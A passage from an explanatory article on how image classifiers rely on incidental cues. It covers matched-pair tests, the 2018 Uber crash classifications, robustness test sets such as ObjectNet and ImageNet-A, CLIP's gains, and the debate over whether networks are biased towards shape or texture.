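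On 100 new pictures chosen to separate the two classifiers, all sharp side views of fat-tyred bicycles, the first gets every one wrong and the second gets every one right. Blurring the middle of every vehicle in the original set, but not the tyres, leaves the first at 95% accuracy and lowers the second to about 50%. At dusk, a person who knows what a motorcycle is would make the same mistakes as the second classifier.

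Looking at the individual errors would help somewhat. If all the misclassified bicycles had fat tyres, one would suspect tyre width. But fat-tyred bicycles often appear on snow or sand and tend to have heavier frames, so the background or the frame might have misled the classifier instead. To find out, an experimenter has to change one of these factors and keep the others the same.

### Matched pairs

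The decisive test for bicycles and motorcycles uses two images of the same vehicle, in the same place and light, that differ only in whether it has pedals or an engine. The edit has to replace one with the other, because a bicycle with both is arguably a moped, and a network that still called it a bicycle would not clearly be wrong. A second pair of images keeps the pedals and changes only the tyres.

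It is better to compare the network's scores than to count how often the label changes. With the softmax function, the difference between the scores of two classes equals the logarithm of the ratio of their percentages:

d = z_motorcycle - z_bicycle = ln(p_motorcycle / p_bicycle)

The effect of an edit is the change in d. In another invented example, a network with only these two classes gives the original photograph 20% for motorcycle and 80% for bicycle, so d is -1.39. Replacing the pedals with an engine raises the motorcycle share to 60% and d to 0.41, an effect of about 1.8. Widening the tyres instead raises the share to 90% and d to 2.20, an effect of about 3.6. Both edits change the label, but widening the tyres has twice the effect of adding the engine. A network with a robust concept would respond strongly to the engine and barely to the tyres.

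The experiment also needs a control, because a network might respond to any dark, bulky object in the middle of the frame. One could put a toolbox of the same size where the engine would go and see whether d changes as much. Using many different engines, including electric ones, would help show whether the network recognises engines or only responds to the ridged metal of a cooling system. Passing all these checks would show only that the network's label follows the part that defines the class when that part is visible, not that the network has learned how an engine moves a vehicle.

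The experiments on traffic signs come close to this test in one respect, because their images differed only in the pictogram. Maletzky and colleagues placed each of the three designs on the same signs, with the same backgrounds and the same pattern of rain. Networks trained on the proposed Austrian set often misread "motorcycle" as "moped", while those trained on the other sets did not. The team suggests that the other sets may have avoided this error because the current Austrian motorcycle faces the opposite way from the moped, and the German one has a rider. If this is right, the networks separated the two classes partly by a detail that has nothing to do with the difference between a motorcycle and a moped.

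They also trained networks on the current Austrian and German pictograms together and tested them on the proposed set. Overall accuracy fell from 98.7% to 85.5%. The networks labelled 50.3% of the motorcycle signs "truck" and 15.9% "moped". Both motorcycle designs in the training set show a rider, and the proposed one does not. Maps of the image regions that contributed most to the networks' answers also suggested that the rider mattered. The team cautions that confirming this would take further experiments, since the new drawing differs from the old ones in other ways too. Adding a rider to the new pictogram and changing nothing else would test it. Whatever the cause, the answer "truck" suggests that the networks had not learned what a motorcycle looks like. When the team added the proposed pictograms to the training images, accuracy on them rose to over 98%. This shows that the networks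 could learn the new drawings, but not that they had stopped relying on incidental details.

Some suitable bicycle images already exist. *BIKED* (Regenwetter, Curry and Ahmed, 2021) describes a collection of about 4,500 bicycle designs made with computer-aided design software. Each design has a picture of the whole bicycle and separate pictures of parts such as the frame, wheels and cranks (the arms that hold the pedals). The parts keep their original size and position, and each picture includes areas that other parts would normally cover. An experimenter could therefore remove the cranks without leaving a hole in the frame, which avoids one of the traces that photo editing tends to leave. But the team removed the few motorcycles and scooters by hand, so someone would still have to draw the engines. The pictures are also clean drawings on plain backgrounds, and a network trained on photographs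 might do badly on them for reasons unrelated to which parts are shown.

### The Uber crash of 2018

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when a system cannot classify an object consistently. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the car's automated driving system had classified her. The system used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown.

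| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None predicted |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Drives along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Rides along the next lane |
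| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The system predicted an object's movement from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its label, such as following the lane. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the previous positions and treated the woman as a new object. It often predicted that she would stay where she was, although she had been walking steadily towards the car's path. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to make a new prediction, it predicted that she would travel along the road instead of across it.

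The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her within Uber's limits on automatic braking. It then delayed braking for one second, as designed, to guard against false alarms. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard merely to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The human operator, who was supposed to take over, had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds. The wrong labels were one of several causes, and Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history when its label changes.

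The case is weaker evidence about concepts than it may seem. The NTSB attributes the first label to radar and the later ones to lidar, so these were not errors in classifying photographs. The woman became visible in the forward camera recordings only about two seconds before impact, after most of the label changes had occurred. The record also does not show how close the scores for the different labels were. A system with a good concept of a pedestrian might be uncertain how to label a distant person partly hidden by a bicycle, and could still have predicted her path if it had kept her earlier positions.

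Some evidence, however, suggests that the system relied on location, which does not define the class. According to the NTSB, it never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and its design did not allow for jaywalking. Pedestrians are often at crosswalks, but a person on foot elsewhere is still a pedestrian. If location did affect the label, this was a design fault and not necessarily something a network had learned from its training data. The report also describes how the system could predict the path of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, so location may not be the whole explanation. The bicycle may have contributed too. One could test this by deleting the bicycle's reflections from the recorded lidar data, running the data through the same software again, and seeing whether the label changed to "pedestrian".

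## Test sets of unusual photographs, drawings and objects

A network that has learned what a bicycle is should still recognise one that lies upside down in a kitchen or appears in a pencil sketch. Since 2019, researchers have built several large collections of such pictures to test classifiers trained on ImageNet. The objects all belong to ImageNet classes, so one of the classifier's labels is always correct, and the collections test covariate shift. When the collections first appeared, classifiers were far less accurate on most of them than on ImageNet. Newer models have recovered much of the lost accuracy, but researchers disagree about whether they do better because they learn better features or because they saw similar pictures in training.

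### ImageNet, collected a second time

The mildest of these tests uses ordinary photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the procedure used to build ImageNet's validation set to see whether networks would score as well on new pictures from the same source. They collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals. Online workers then saw grids of 48 candidates for a class and selected the ones that showed it. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also included original validation photographs, so the team could choose new ones with similar selection frequencies. The resulting set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs, ten for each class.

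All the networks did worse on the new test set. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 photographs, sampling error is only about one percentage point, too small to explain these drops. Newer networks lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking barely changed. This is evidence against another possible cause, that researchers had spent years choosing designs by their score on the original validation set and ended up with networks suited to those particular photographs. If that were the cause, newer networks should have lost the most, because they are the product of more such choices.

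Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder, probably because of small differences in how workers had selected them. To see how much selection matters, they drew two more sets from the same pool. On photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected, accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points instead of 11.8. On the ten most frequently selected photographs per class, networks scored 2.1 points higher than on the original set. The choice of photographs can therefore change accuracy a great deal, even when all the labels are correct.

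The original figure may also be too high. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites a later analysis by Engstrom and colleagues, who found statistical biases in how Recht's team had built the set and, after correcting for them, estimated the loss in accuracy at 3.6 points. Some loss does seem to be specific to networks, since the trained people Shankar and colleagues tested did equally well on both collections.

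### Household objects in unusual positions

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) changes the conditions more drastically by using pictures that paid workers took of objects in their own homes. An internet search mostly finds objects in typical positions and places, because people post photographs they want to share. For ObjectNet, the instructions specified a randomly chosen room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. An animated box on the worker's phone showed how to turn the object and then served as a guide for lining it up. The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 pictures, and the team kept 50,000 of them, from 313 classes, 113 of which also exist in ImageNet. Boris Katz, a member of the team, explains in Axios' *An obstacle course to make AI better* that a robot should recognise an upside-down chair on the floor and not call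 it a backpack.

On the shared classes, six well-known networks scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, got 29% right. In a preliminary test, seven people named the objects in the pictures correctly about 95% of the time. ResNet-152's accuracy was 60% to 80% for plungers, safety pins and drills, but below 5% for plates, pitchers and French presses.

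The team knew the room, angle and rotation for every picture, so it could compare accuracy across them. The best and worst backgrounds differed by about 15 points, the camera angles by 15 and the rotations by 20. In the most favourable conditions, accuracy was mostly back to its ImageNet level. This comparison probably overstates the effect, because the team ranked the conditions by accuracy separately for each class. With about 160 photographs per class and 50 rotations, each rotation has only about three photographs, so some rotations will rank best by luck.

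The objects' surroundings also lowered accuracy. In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points when networks saw only the object, but it was still at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet.

Barbu and colleagues also retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet pictures of the shared classes. Eight pictures per class raised accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 per class raised it to only 50%. Retraining the last layer only reweights existing features, so those features seem to have been poor at separating many of these objects in unusual positions, although more training pictures might have raised accuracy further.

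### Photographs that a network got wrong

ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected because image classifiers got them wrong. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) chose 200 ImageNet classes distinct enough that confusing any two would be a serious mistake. They downloaded photographs of these classes from Flickr, the nature website iNaturalist and other sites, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted a photograph if any crop produced the right answer, or if either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They also limited how often the same confusion could occur, and then picked out clear pictures by hand. They started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies, of which 8,925 remained after the network filtering and 80 ended up in the set.

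The finished collection has 7,500 photographs. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2% of them right, whereas ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on standard photographs of the same classes. The team estimates that its own members would get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. (A companion set, ImageNet-O, contains objects from outside the label set.)

After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, the team described several kinds of error. In one, networks labeled bicycles, and even circles, as tricycles, as would be expected if they had learned that round shapes indicate a tricycle. Wheels help distinguish tricycles from dogs and teapots, but a network that relies on them too heavily will apply the label to anything round.

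The mistakes on an American alligator in the water were stranger. The network's answer changed erratically from one video frame to the next, and classifiers labeled other pictures of swimming alligators as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel. A cue applied too widely could explain these mistakes as well. For example, a rough, brownish surface might suggest rock in one frame and fur in another. But the team inferred its explanations from the pictures and from maps of the regions that influenced the answers, and did not change the alligator's skin or the water to test which mattered.

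The 2.2% figure also exaggerates how bad ResNet-50 is compared with other networks. In a hypothetical example, networks A and B each misclassify 100 of 1,000 photographs, including 60 that both get wrong. On a test set made up of A's 100 errors, A scores 0% and B scores 40%, although they are equally accurate on the whole collection. A set made up of B's errors would reverse the scores.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found this kind of distortion in ImageNet-A. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs scored close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Among more accurate networks, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. A test set that looks extremely hard may be hard mainly for the network used to select it and for weaker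 ones.

The photographs were difficult for other networks besides ResNet-50. DenseNet-121, which has a different design and was not used to select the photographs, also scored about 2%. The larger version of a vision transformer, which processes images quite differently, scored 28.2%. These networks evidently shared many of ResNet-50's weaknesses.

### Drawings, toys and sculptures

ImageNet's makers told their workers to leave out paintings and drawings, so a network trained on it has seen few of them. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al.) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. ResNet-50's accuracy on these classes fell from 92.1% on ordinary photographs to 36.1% on ImageNet-R.

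*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduces ImageNet-Sketch, a test set with 50 black-and-white pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its makers searched Google for "sketch of" followed by the class name and removed unsuitable results by hand. Where too few sketches remained, they added flipped or rotated copies. AlexNet classified 12.0% of the pictures correctly.

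AlexNet mistook a drawing of a tricycle for a safety pin, with 51% confidence. The team suspected that part of the drawing, probably the frame that supports the seat, looked like the bent wire of a pin. The team had also trained a version of AlexNet that was penalised for making predictions from small patches of an image, and this version identified the tricycle with 93% confidence. That fits the team's explanation, but the overall benefit was small. The new version, whose accuracy was 13.1%, recognised 1,617 sketches that the original had missed, but missed 1,098 that the original had recognised. It also mistook three keyboards for crossword puzzles. Two of them had missing keys, which made their overall layout look like a crossword grid.

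### Scores since the first tests

The best models no longer score as low as those tested in 2019 and 2020. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a contrastive image-text model from Meta. On three of the sets, it regained most or all of the accuracy that earlier networks had lost. CoCa, the image-text model that also did best on ImageNet-M, had already scored high on the other two in 2022.

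| Test set | Network tested early on | Ordinary photographs | New set | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 80.2% (Perception Encoder, 2025) |
| ObjectNet | ResNet-152 | roughly 70% | 29% | 88.2% (Perception Encoder, 2025) |
| ImageNet-A | ResNet-50 | at least 90% | 2.2% | 92.6% (Perception Encoder, 2025) |
| ImageNet-R | ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 96.5% (CoCa, 2022) |
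| ImageNet-Sketch | AlexNet | 56.5% | 12.0% | 77.6% (CoCa, 2022) |

The rows are not directly comparable. AlexNet dates from 2012, so it was already a weak network when ImageNet-Sketch appeared. Perception Encoder scored higher on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, where it scored 85.4%. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes to choose from, while ObjectNet has 113 and ImageNet-A has 200. Even so, the photographs that once seemed the hardest are no longer a major obstacle. On ImageNetV2, which has the same classes as ImageNet, Perception Encoder scored about five points lower.

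### Effective robustness

A network may score higher on an unusual test set because it is a better classifier in general, not because it is better at classifying unusual pictures in particular. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that accuracy on ordinary photographs strongly predicted accuracy on new test sets. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, the relationship was almost exactly linear for ImageNetV2 and close to linear for ObjectNet.

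Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of how such a line could arise, though they don't claim it is the true explanation. In this model, each photograph has a difficulty, each network has a level of skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two. When the photographs are slightly harder, all the networks lose accuracy in a regular way and their order stays the same. The line is therefore not evidence that better networks have formed more robust concepts, since networks that only picked up more surface statistics could also follow it.

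Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as the accuracy that a network has above the line:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new set - accuracy predicted from the original set

For ImageNetV2, the line that Recht and colleagues calculated is

predicted accuracy = 1.11 × ImageNet accuracy - 20.2

PNASNet scored 82.9% on ImageNet, so the line predicts 1.11 × 82.9 - 20.2 = 71.8%. It scored 72.2%, which gives an effective robustness of 0.4 points. That is within the sampling error, so PNASNet was about as robust as one would expect from its general accuracy. (Taori and colleagues first rescale the accuracies, so their line differs slightly from this one.)

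A training method can put a network above the line without being useful, because it could lower accuracy on both sets but lower it less on the new one. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the difference between a network's accuracy on the new set with the method and without it. A method should both put the network above the line and raise its accuracy on the new set.

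Most methods designed to make networks more robust helped little on test sets of real photographs. The main exceptions were networks trained on far more data, but the gains were small and not all of these networks benefited. The best known of them, EfficientNet-L2, was trained using a pool of 300 million additional images. Its ImageNet accuracy predicted a loss of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, but it lost only 7.5, an effective robustness of 1.1 points. Another network trained on the same 300 million images did slightly worse than its ImageNet accuracy predicted.

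### Why CLIP rose above the line

CLIP did much better. Radford and colleagues tested it on seven sets, including the five described here, without training it on ImageNet. It reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new sets by up to 75%.

Radford and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven other sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which closely follows ImageNet's collection process, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. The extra accuracy evidently came from patterns specific to ImageNet-like photographs. These could be spurious correlations, but the researchers say they don't know.

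Learning from captions does not by itself explain CLIP's advantage, and the more likely cause is the huge collection of web images on which it was trained. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes CLIP-style models trained on ImageNet pictures with captions. These models roughly followed the same line as classifiers trained on the same pictures without captions. Models of this kind in *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the unusual sets.

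Such a collection might help by showing so many different views of each object that the model has to learn better features, or simply by including pictures like those in the test. Drawings and toys are common on the web, so ImageNet-R may be unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet but not to CLIP.

Exact copies of test images in the training data explain little of CLIP's accuracy. Radford and colleagues searched for such copies and found a median overlap of 2.2% across the test sets, which rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. ObjectNet had no overlap, because its photographs are newer than the training data. However, a duplicate search does not count different drawings of the same kind of object, and training on those might help CLIP just as much as exact copies.

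CLIP's results on handwritten digits suggest that familiarity matters. It got 88% right on MNIST, a standard collection, and did worse than a simple linear classifier on raw pixels. CLIP's developers found almost no similar images in its training data. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP was more robust than standard ImageNet models on sets like ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, but generally not on the other tests. If it had learned concepts that hold under any change of appearance, its advantage would probably be more even.

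In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on a filtered version of LAION, an open collection of image-text pairs from the web. They removed every LAION image that was more similar to a test picture than that picture's closest match in ImageNet's training set. Accuracy fell on some of the test sets but remained high overall. Close matches could therefore explain only part of CLIP's advantage, which was good evidence that CLIP had also learned better features.

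Their later study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), suggests otherwise. They separated LAION by style into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings. CLIP models trained on only one of these did considerably worse on the other, and the team concluded that much of the original model's success came from training on images in the relevant style.

The two results are compatible. Removing the closest matches to a sketch of a bicycle still leaves many other sketches from which a network can learn how drawings represent objects. Apparently it can apply this to new drawings, but has much more trouble with them if it has trained only on photographs. This ability goes beyond memorising test pictures but falls short of a concept that holds in any style. People also grow up with drawings, so needing some exposure to them does not by itself show that a network lacks the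 concept.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built LAION-C to test models on images that would be unfamiliar even after training on the web. Older tests with blurred or heavily compressed pictures no longer serve this purpose, because such pictures are common online. LAION-C uses six artificial distortions. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other images, and another covers parts of it with stickers. These distortions were difficult for many models, including the multimodal language models GPT-4o and Gemini, but the best models matched or outperformed the best human participants. The best current networks can therefore recognize objects despite unfamiliar distortions, though this success may not carry over to new styles of drawing.

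### From a lower score to a cue

A large drop in accuracy on new pictures shows that some rule the network learned does not carry over to them, but not which rule. For example, a pencil sketch of a bicycle lacks the colours, textures, shading and usually the background of a photograph, and the network may have relied on any of these.

Comparing training methods can narrow down the possible causes of these mistakes. One method repaints training photographs in the style of artworks, which makes texture a less reliable cue. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it reduced ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 58.5%. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, the same method raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 points. Reliance on texture seems to explain some of the mistakes on drawings but very few of those on ImageNet-A. The comparison also shows that one test set cannot measure every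 kind of robustness.

Another approach is to collect pictures that differ in one recorded respect. *The Many Faces of Robustness* trained networks to recognise types of business from Google Street View pictures of storefronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico, then tested them on pictures in which only the country, the year or the camera differed. A different year or camera had little effect, but error rates roughly doubled on storefronts in France. French storefronts differ from North American ones in both architecture and design, and photographs of real streets cannot show which of these misled the networks.

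## Experiments that separate shape from texture

In *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, Khurshudov (2015) ran a photograph of a sofa with leopard-print upholstery through CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. CaffeNet returned class 290, which is jaguar in ImageNet's usual numbering. He also tried commercial services, including Google's and Microsoft's, and none recognised the sofa once he turned the picture on its side.

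His explanation is that spots are a good cue for telling big cats apart. A jaguar's spots form large rings with a dot inside, a leopard's rings are smaller, and a cheetah has plain spots. A leopard's outline changes whenever it climbs or curls up, but the spots stay visible. CaffeNet is a convolutional network, so it scans the whole picture with the same small filters and can detect spots anywhere. A network that relied only on spots would label almost every leopard correctly. Leopard-print sofas are so rare in the training data that mislabelling them would barely increase its training error.

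One photograph is weak evidence for this, since CaffeNet might also have failed to recognize the same sofa in plain grey fabric. Later experiments controlled shape and texture separately.

### Cue conflict

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which shape and texture belong to different classes. They define texture as a pattern with much the same statistics throughout, and shape as the contours that describe an object's form. They used 16 everyday categories, including bicycle, cat, bottle and truck.

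1. They collected 160 pictures of single objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. An animal's texture was its skin or fur. For a manufactured object, it was a picture full of copies, such as rows of bottles.
2. They kept only pictures that four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet all classified correctly.
3. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the local patterns of another, to produce images such as a cat with elephant skin. They made five images for each of the 256 combinations of shape and texture category, 1,280 in all. The analysis leaves out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.
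4. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. For the networks, the team translated ImageNet's classes into the same categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

The result is a score called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another group of people, told to ignore the shapes and pick the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias, so how people understood the task doesn't fully explain the difference.

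The team had also tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. But networks trained on photographs may fail on drawings just because drawings are unfamiliar, a problem style transfer was meant to avoid. As a further check, the team cut textures into the shape of an object and put them on a white background. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images, so the size of this bias depends partly on how the images are made.

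### Answers that vanish from the score

If a network gives 200 shape answers, 500 texture answers and 300 answers that match neither, its shape bias is 200 / (200 + 500) = 0.29. The score excludes the 300 other answers, so a network with 20 shape answers, 50 texture answers and 930 others would also score 0.29, even though only 70 of its 1,000 answers matched either the shape or the texture.

Networks often name neither the shape's class nor the texture's class. Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of their images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested ImageNet-trained convolutional networks on the same images. When the networks could use any ImageNet label, they named the shape's class 4% of the time on average and the texture's class 21% of the time. When they could use only the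 benchmark's categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, shape bias (the share of shape answers among shape and texture answers) is 16% with all labels and 40% with the benchmark's categories, for the same networks and images.

Shape bias can also rise when a network gets worse. Kim and colleagues compressed ResNets by storing their numbers less precisely, down to 2 bits each. Stronger compression lowered ImageNet accuracy but raised shape bias on the cue-conflict images. Separate tests of shape and texture showed that the networks were becoming less sensitive to both.

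### Training on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the texture bias came from the networks' design or their training by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In these pictures, called Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer indicates the class, but the larger contours mostly remain. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22% for one trained on the original pictures. Since both networks had the same design, the training pictures must have caused the original bias.

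Features from stylised training also carried over better to other images. The network trained on stylised images reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ones, whereas a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images reached 16.4% on stylised ones. Training on both collections and then fine-tuning on ImageNet raised top-1 accuracy from 76.1% to 76.7%. The network trained only on stylised images was also more robust to almost every distortion tested, such as added noise and reduced contrast. The exception was blur, perhaps because the network had learned to use the many sharp edges in paintings.

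Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to recognise shape. However, a network can raise its shape bias just by ignoring texture, which might also explain the gains on distorted pictures.

### Classifying from small patches

If small details are enough to classify ImageNet images, training on them may not teach a network how the parts of an object fit together. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested whether such details are enough, using networks called BagNets. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 modified so that each of its final features depends on a small square patch of the image. It calculates a score for every class from each patch separately, averages the scores over all patches and applies softmax. The average doesn't depend on where the patches were, so a BagNet can't use their arrangement.

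Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested these networks on both ordinary and stylised pictures. The table gives top-5 accuracy on pictures 224 pixels wide.

| Network | Patch width | Ordinary ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | No such limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |

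Brendel and Bethge give slightly higher figures for ordinary pictures, 80.5% with 17-pixel patches and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. A 33-pixel patch covers only about 2% of the picture. A BagNet matched AlexNet even with 17-pixel patches.

Some of the patches that contributed most to each class were odd. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. They also mistook text on T-shirts for book jackets. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a complete bicycle.

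BagNets show that a network can do well on ImageNet without using the arrangement of parts, but not that ordinary networks work this way. To test whether they do, Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures with an algorithm that keeps local patterns but destroys the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled pictures much harder to recognize. Brendel and Bethge also covered several separate patches of a picture, either one at a time or all together. In a BagNet, the individual effects add up to the effect of covering all the patches. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks, which evidently combine distant parts more.

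### Removing one cue at a time

The main challenge to the texture hypothesis is *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, by Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025). They make three objections to the cue-conflict images and procedure:

- The "texture" also contains colours and pieces of outline. An image textured with chairs, for example, still shows parts of chairs.
- The texture fills the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence over the whole picture receives more of it.
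- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have directed their attention to shape.

Their own experiment weakens one cue in an ordinary photograph and measures how much accuracy remains, rather than setting cues against each other. They chose 50 photographs for each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. They disrupted global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. They used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

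The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
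| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network. The four networks below it are transformers, which divide a picture into patches and combine information across them.

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, but only 28% when the 6 × 6 shuffle disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. The same design did much better with longer, more varied training, so the design alone doesn't explain the weakness. CLIP came closest to people on all four tests.

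The pattern held for 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which lost more accuracy from disrupted local shape than from reduced texture. The exceptions included corn, zebra and stone wall, which are recognisable from a small piece of surface. Networks trained on satellite and aerial pictures relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

### The authors' limits

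Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no alteration isolates one cue perfectly. Their filter leaves some texture, and shuffling leaves some shape. Shuffling also creates straight edges between the pieces, which might themselves mislead a network. To check this, the team drew the same edges on the original picture without moving any pieces. With an 8 × 8 grid, the edges alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, while full shuffling reduced it to 7%. The artificial edges therefore account for a large part of the loss, but not all of it. On the same test, ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% of its accuracy with the edges alone and 35% with full shuffling.

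The results may also overstate the modern networks' abilities because modern training often covers or replaces rectangles in the training pictures. This is a bit like shuffling, so it may have partly prepared the networks for the test. The human experiment was also narrow, with brief exposures and only 16 possible answers.

### Why the two tests can disagree

A cue-conflict test measures whether a network follows shape or texture when the two indicate different classes. A suppression test weakens or removes one cue and measures whether the network can still classify the image using the others. The same network can therefore look biased towards texture in the first test and reliant on shape in the second.

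In an invented example, a network adds up points for each class and picks the class with the most. An ordinary photograph of a cat gives "cat" 4 points from shape and 3 from texture. The best wrong class gets 3.5, even if either cue is removed. "Cat" therefore still wins when the texture is removed but loses when the shape is removed, so the network depends more on shape. In a cue-conflict image, elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat, which doubles the texture's contribution to 6 points. The network classifies the image as "elephant", and its shape bias on such images is zero. If the skin covered only the cat, "elephant" would get 3 points and "cat" would win.

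A suppression test can mislead too. A network might follow texture whenever it is present and use shape only as a substitute, so removing the texture would barely reduce its accuracy. The two alterations may also differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues' filter left about 52% of the texture by their measures, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. These measures have no common unit, but they give reason to doubt that the comparison was fair.

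Part of the disagreement is over what "texture" means. A texture made of many bottles contains bottle necks and shoulders, which Geirhos and colleagues count as texture and Burgert and colleagues would call local shape. A BagNet can also use these details if they fit inside a patch.

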